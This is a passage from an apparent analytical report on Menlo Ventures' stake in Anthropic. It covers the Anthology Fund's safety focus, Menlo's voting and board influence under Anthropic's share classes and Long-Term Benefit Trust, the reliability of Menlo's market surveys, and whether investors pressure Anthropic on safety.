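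Including later companies lowers the proportion that work on safety. Menlo named at least 21 Anthology companies in its posts between December 2024 and June 2026, and Goodfire is still the only clear safety company among them, or about 5 percent. Adding Astrix raises the share to about 10 percent. Some of the others may do a lot of good, such as Chai Discovery, which builds AI models for finding drugs, but they are not making AI itself safer. This count leaves out roughly two-thirds of the portfolio, which could include more safety work, although Menlo would have had good reason to publicize it.

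The share is similar when measured in dollars. If Menlo put $15 million into Goodfire's Series A, that was 6 percent of the reported $250 million. Menlo did not supply all of the $7 million initial raise, but even adding the full amount would keep the share below 9 percent. Menlo's undisclosed investment in the February 2026 round could raise the figure.

Menlo still listed trust and safety tools among the fund's focus areas in September 2025. A month later, it described the fund's plans without mentioning safety. It wrote that the fund would keep backing very young AI companies, strategic partners of Anthropic and new uses of Claude, and that Menlo hoped to meet more founders in healthcare and consumer products.

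## Does Menlo have influence over Anthropic?

Menlo has no seat on Anthropic's board. Spark's Yasmin Razavi is the only investor on it, according to the Reuters article that VCCircle carried. By contrast, when Murphy worked at the venture firm Kleiner Perkins early in his career, he attended every Google board meeting from the firm's investment until Google went public, he said in the interview that Huxiu translated.

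### What rights did Menlo have before the IPO?

Venture investors usually buy preferred stock, which carries rights that common stock lacks. At Anthropic, these included the right to elect a director. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the pseudonymous blogger loops (2026) described a seven-seat board six weeks before the IPO. Holders of common stock elected Dario Amodei and Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, controlled four seats, one of them vacant. Holders of voting preferred stock elected Razavi.

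Menlo could presumably vote on the board seat held by Razavi, a partner at another firm, so any voice it had on the board came through her. Her seat carried some extra power. If she opposed certain new share issues, such as those for an employee option plan, investors' protections against dilution took effect. Under earlier versions of Anthropic's certificate of incorporation, some decisions needed either her approval or that of 61 percent of the directors.

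Investors in private companies often negotiate other rights, such as regular financial reports, a veto over some decisions, or an observer seat, which lets them attend board meetings without voting. It is unclear whether Menlo had any of these. They would normally appear in an investors' rights agreement, which Anthropic kept private until it filed the S-1. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) lists the agreement among the filing's 33 exhibits. Menlo probably saw some confidential figures in 2024, because Anthropic made it promise not to share financial information with its limited partners. Rights of this kind usually end when a company goes public.

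Preferred shareholders also had a say over the trust itself. AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a post from June 2024, sets out the votes needed to rewrite the certificate's rules on the trust from November 2025 onward. There were two ways to do it, and both also required three-quarters of the board:

- 75 percent of the founders' voting common stock, 50 percent of the Series A preferred stock, and 75 percent of the other voting preferred stock
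- 85 percent of all voting stock, excluding the trust's own

Menlo first invested in the Series C, so its votes counted among the "other" preferred stock. Just over a quarter of that group's votes could block the first method, but Menlo had far fewer and would have needed other investors to vote with it. Investors in the Series G and H alone received about 14 percent of Anthropic, so Menlo's 1.5 percent was at most about a tenth of the group, unless many of the new shares carried no votes.

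By October 2026, it was unclear whether other shareholders could still override the trust. loops read the latest certificate as giving them no way to do so, and guessed that any such mechanism was in the trust's own agreement.

### Who decides now?

In the S-1, Anthropic set out five classes of stock. They separate control of the company from ownership of its profits.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Economic rights |
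|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and, most likely, Menlo | One per share | Yes |
| N | Strategic business partners | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1 percent on general matters, including the election of the other directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Limited matters only | No |

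The trust has gained power gradually. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the original plan, under which the trustees would elect a growing number of directors. The trustees choose their own successors, so shareholders do not control the trust by choosing its members. The astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs became a trustee in October 2026 (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*).

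The founders control most matters that the trust does not. Their single Class F share gives them more votes than all other shareholders combined on general matters. Dario Amodei also votes two charities' shares under irrevocable proxies, according to Rijo.

Menlo's share of the votes is even smaller than its share of the company. If the 28.4 percent of Anthropic's stock that belongs to Amazon and Google carries no votes, the remaining 71.6 percent carries 49.9 percent of the votes. A 1.5 percent stake, all of it Class A, would then give Menlo about 1 percent of all votes. The highest estimate of its stake, 2.2 percent of outstanding shares, would give it about 1.5 percent.

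Menlo cannot elect or remove a director or block a decision the founders support. Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs* reports that Anthropic warned that voting shareholders may find it difficult to replace directors and managers. Menlo can still vote, question management and, once the resale restrictions end, sell its shares. Delaware law also lets shareholders who own at least $2 million of stock in a listed public benefit corporation sue its directors for failing to balance profit with the company's other duties. Menlo easily qualifies, but suing would risk losing Anthropic's goodwill, which it values.

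Menlo may also have lost its small say in the trust's future. Mowshowitz concluded from the S-1 that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If so, they no longer need the consent of outside investors, which they needed under the 2024 rules.

### Does Menlo have informal influence?

Menlo's money gave it the most leverage in early 2024, when the $750 million round was almost nine times Anthropic's reported revenue for the previous year. Murphy said he and another partner practically became Anthropic's full-time fundraisers for several months.

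That leverage has almost disappeared, because Anthropic would hardly be affected if Menlo refused to invest again. Mowshowitz calculated from the S-1 that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion, before receiving any money from the IPO. Menlo invested about $1 billion in total, less than 1 percent of the amount raised. According to an editor's note in Huxiu, Anthropic's operations also produced $3.93 billion of cash in the first half of 2026, after consuming $2.64 billion in 2025.

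Advice is a more plausible source of influence. Murphy said Menlo helped Anthropic with strategic problems, hiring, and finding customers. But he credited the company's most important commercial change, its turn toward business customers, to its alliances with Amazon and Google. He said Anthropic's founders had not expected to run a company that sold mainly to businesses.

In the excerpts that Huxiu published, Murphy did not describe Menlo pressing Anthropic over safety, government policy or its 2026 dispute with the Pentagon about military uses of Claude. The omission is weak evidence that Menlo never did so, because investors rarely publicize disagreements with companies they have invested in, and Anthropic was in the quiet period before its IPO, when securities rules discourage such comments.

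Murphy was less reserved in defending Anthropic's finances. He argued that a headline about the company burning $42 billion largely reflected non-cash accounting adjustments. He also predicted that Anthropic would reach $100 billion of revenue in less than a third of the 19 years Google took. The podcast's host had also invested in Anthropic, so both speakers stood to gain if others believed these claims. Such advocacy may help Anthropic find customers and shareholders, but it gives Menlo no control over what the company does.

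### How reliable are Menlo's market reports?

Menlo also publishes reports on how businesses use AI and ranks Anthropic against its competitors in them. For one report, it surveyed 495 decision-makers at US companies. Before the S-1 appeared, AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* used this survey as one of two main pieces of evidence about Anthropic's business. Anthropic had by then published annualized revenue figures but no quarterly revenue, profit margins or information on how much it relied on its largest customers, so a shareholder's survey helped fill the gap.

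Menlo has a conflict of interest because a high ranking may persuade more businesses to choose Claude, which would raise the value of Menlo's shares. AllMind identified Menlo as an Anthropic investor, but this does not show how much the conflict affected the results.

The size of the sample is a smaller concern. If Menlo had chosen the 495 people at random from all such decision-makers, a result of 50 percent would have a margin of error of about 4 points. Selection could cause a much larger error, for example if companies that already dealt with Menlo were more likely to answer. The choice of measure could too, because a tally of users counts a company that spends $10 million on Claude the same as one that spends $10,000, while an estimate of spending does not.

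Anthropic's revenue provides a partial check. Reuters reported that its annualized revenue rose from about $1 billion at the start of 2025 to about $81 billion in October 2026. Growth that fast makes large gains among businesses easy to believe, but it cannot confirm a ranking, which also depends on competitors' sales. A ranking can also go out of date quickly. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic had struggled relative to OpenAI in the third quarter of 2026, even though Anthropic's revenue grew 45 percent in three months.

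### How has Anthropic influenced Menlo?

Menlo's visible influence on Anthropic is much smaller than Anthropic's effect on Menlo. In June 2026 Menlo announced that it had raised $3 billion, the most in its history, for two funds, Menlo Ventures XVII for very young companies and Menlo Inflection IV for more established ones. The Next Web described the raise as effectively funded by Menlo's single bet on Anthropic.

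The timing supports this. In September 2025 the two funds had targets of $650 million and $850 million, according to minutes of the Washington State Investment Board's committee, so Menlo raised twice what it had planned. Anthropic's valuation rose about fivefold in the meantime. But other firms also raised huge sums earlier in 2026, including $3.5 billion for Kleiner Perkins and more than $15 billion for Andreessen Horowitz, according to The Next Web. Enthusiasm for AI would therefore probably have helped Menlo even if its investment in Anthropic had done less well.

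Washington's committee had recommended committing up to $375 million to the two funds, a quarter of their combined target. Its staff had suggested $25 million more for Inflection IV. Washington had already committed more than $1.8 billion to Menlo funds since 1981, so its decision is weaker evidence of Anthropic's appeal than a new investor's money would be.

Menlo began turning to AI in about 2021, according to the minutes, before it invested in Anthropic. Murphy said that at the end of 2022 the firm decided to stake everything on AI. In its anniversary post, Menlo said Anthropic was not its first AI investment but called it "our flag-planting moment." Anthropic made the strategy credible to other people and gave Menlo what the firm called a "rare vantage point" on AI models and the businesses forming around them.

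The success also encouraged Menlo to make larger investments. Murphy said the firm had cut its funds some years earlier from more than $1 billion to $400 million so that it could return to early-stage investing. In the year to June 2026, it invested $100 million each in the coding start-up Lovable and the music generator Suno, the same amount it put into Wispr. It also set aside $50 million for new AI research labs, though Murphy expects most of the 70 or more recent entrants to end badly.

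Albourne, Washington's adviser, warned in September 2025 that Menlo's focus on AI introduced "some concentration risk." The warning was about AI as a whole, and Albourne otherwise viewed the firm favorably, saying that the early investment in Anthropic had improved Menlo's reputation. The risk has probably grown since then. A fall in AI valuations would hurt Anthropic and most of Menlo's newer investments at the same time. At the value Reuters gave for the stake, a 15 percent drop in Anthropic's share price would cost Menlo and its limited partners about $3 billion, as much as the firm has just raised. That loss would fall on investors in Menlo's older funds and SPVs, not on the new funds, but it would make the next fundraising harder.

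Menlo's dependence on Anthropic weakens any informal influence it has over the company. Menlo relies on Anthropic's name and contacts to attract start-ups, including through the Anthology Fund, while Anthropic has many other shareholders. A public quarrel would probably hurt Menlo more than Anthropic.

### Do financial investors protect Anthropic or put pressure on it?

Amazon and Google are Anthropic's largest shareholders and also its largest "revenue counterparties" (PitchBook, 2026), so a retreat by either would hurt the company's sales and its funding. Investors such as Menlo have no cloud service to promote, and their money could make Anthropic less dependent on Amazon and Google.

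Menlo's contribution to Anthropic's funding was modest even in 2024. Amazon and Google had promised Anthropic up to $6 billion between them, eight times the size of the Series D. Financial investors have mattered much more since then, because they led the three rounds in which Anthropic raised $108 billion. But they supply only cash, and Anthropic also needs enormous amounts of computing power. Mowshowitz put its commitments to buy computing at roughly $800 billion. Menlo's money can help pay for that, but much of the computing still has to come from Amazon and Google.

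Anthropic's share structure does more to limit the two companies' power. Amazon's preferred stock carried no votes before the IPO, and Anthropic created Class N mainly for partners like Amazon. Rijo reports that Amazon's stake is also capped at 12 percent. Menlo therefore probably has more votes than Amazon, although Amazon owns far more of the company.

Others worry that investors will make it harder for Anthropic to put safety first. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, accepts that the S-1 shows who can pause a model's release, but asks whether they could still do so if Anthropic missed a revenue target. Kahn expects the IPO to put increasing pressure on Anthropic's unusual governance. Mowshowitz saw signs of such pressure in the S-1. He thought Anthropic was trying to sound like a normal company and playing down both the danger of AI and its own willingness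 to make real sacrifices for safety.

Investors can exert this pressure without winning a vote. If they sell because a delayed model has reduced revenue, the share price falls, which makes it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money and reduces the wealth of its founders and employees. The trust's control of the board protects directors from angry shareholders but does not prevent these effects.

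Menlo is a small source of commercial pressure on Anthropic. It has already paid for its shares, so it cannot withhold that money if Anthropic delays a model. Google has much more direct influence because it can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, according to Rijo. A pause that caused Anthropic to miss those targets could immediately cost it funding. Concern about commercial pressure is therefore well founded, but it applies more to Google and the stock market than to Menlo.

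Law professors Fan and Nguyen examined whether the governance models of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI can last while the companies race one another. They want corporate law to require AI start-ups to have a board-level AI safety committee. At Anthropic, the trust and the founders would still choose the directors who sat on the committee, and it would do little to reduce commercial pressure. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body," and the committee could help with that weakness by making particular directors responsible for safety.
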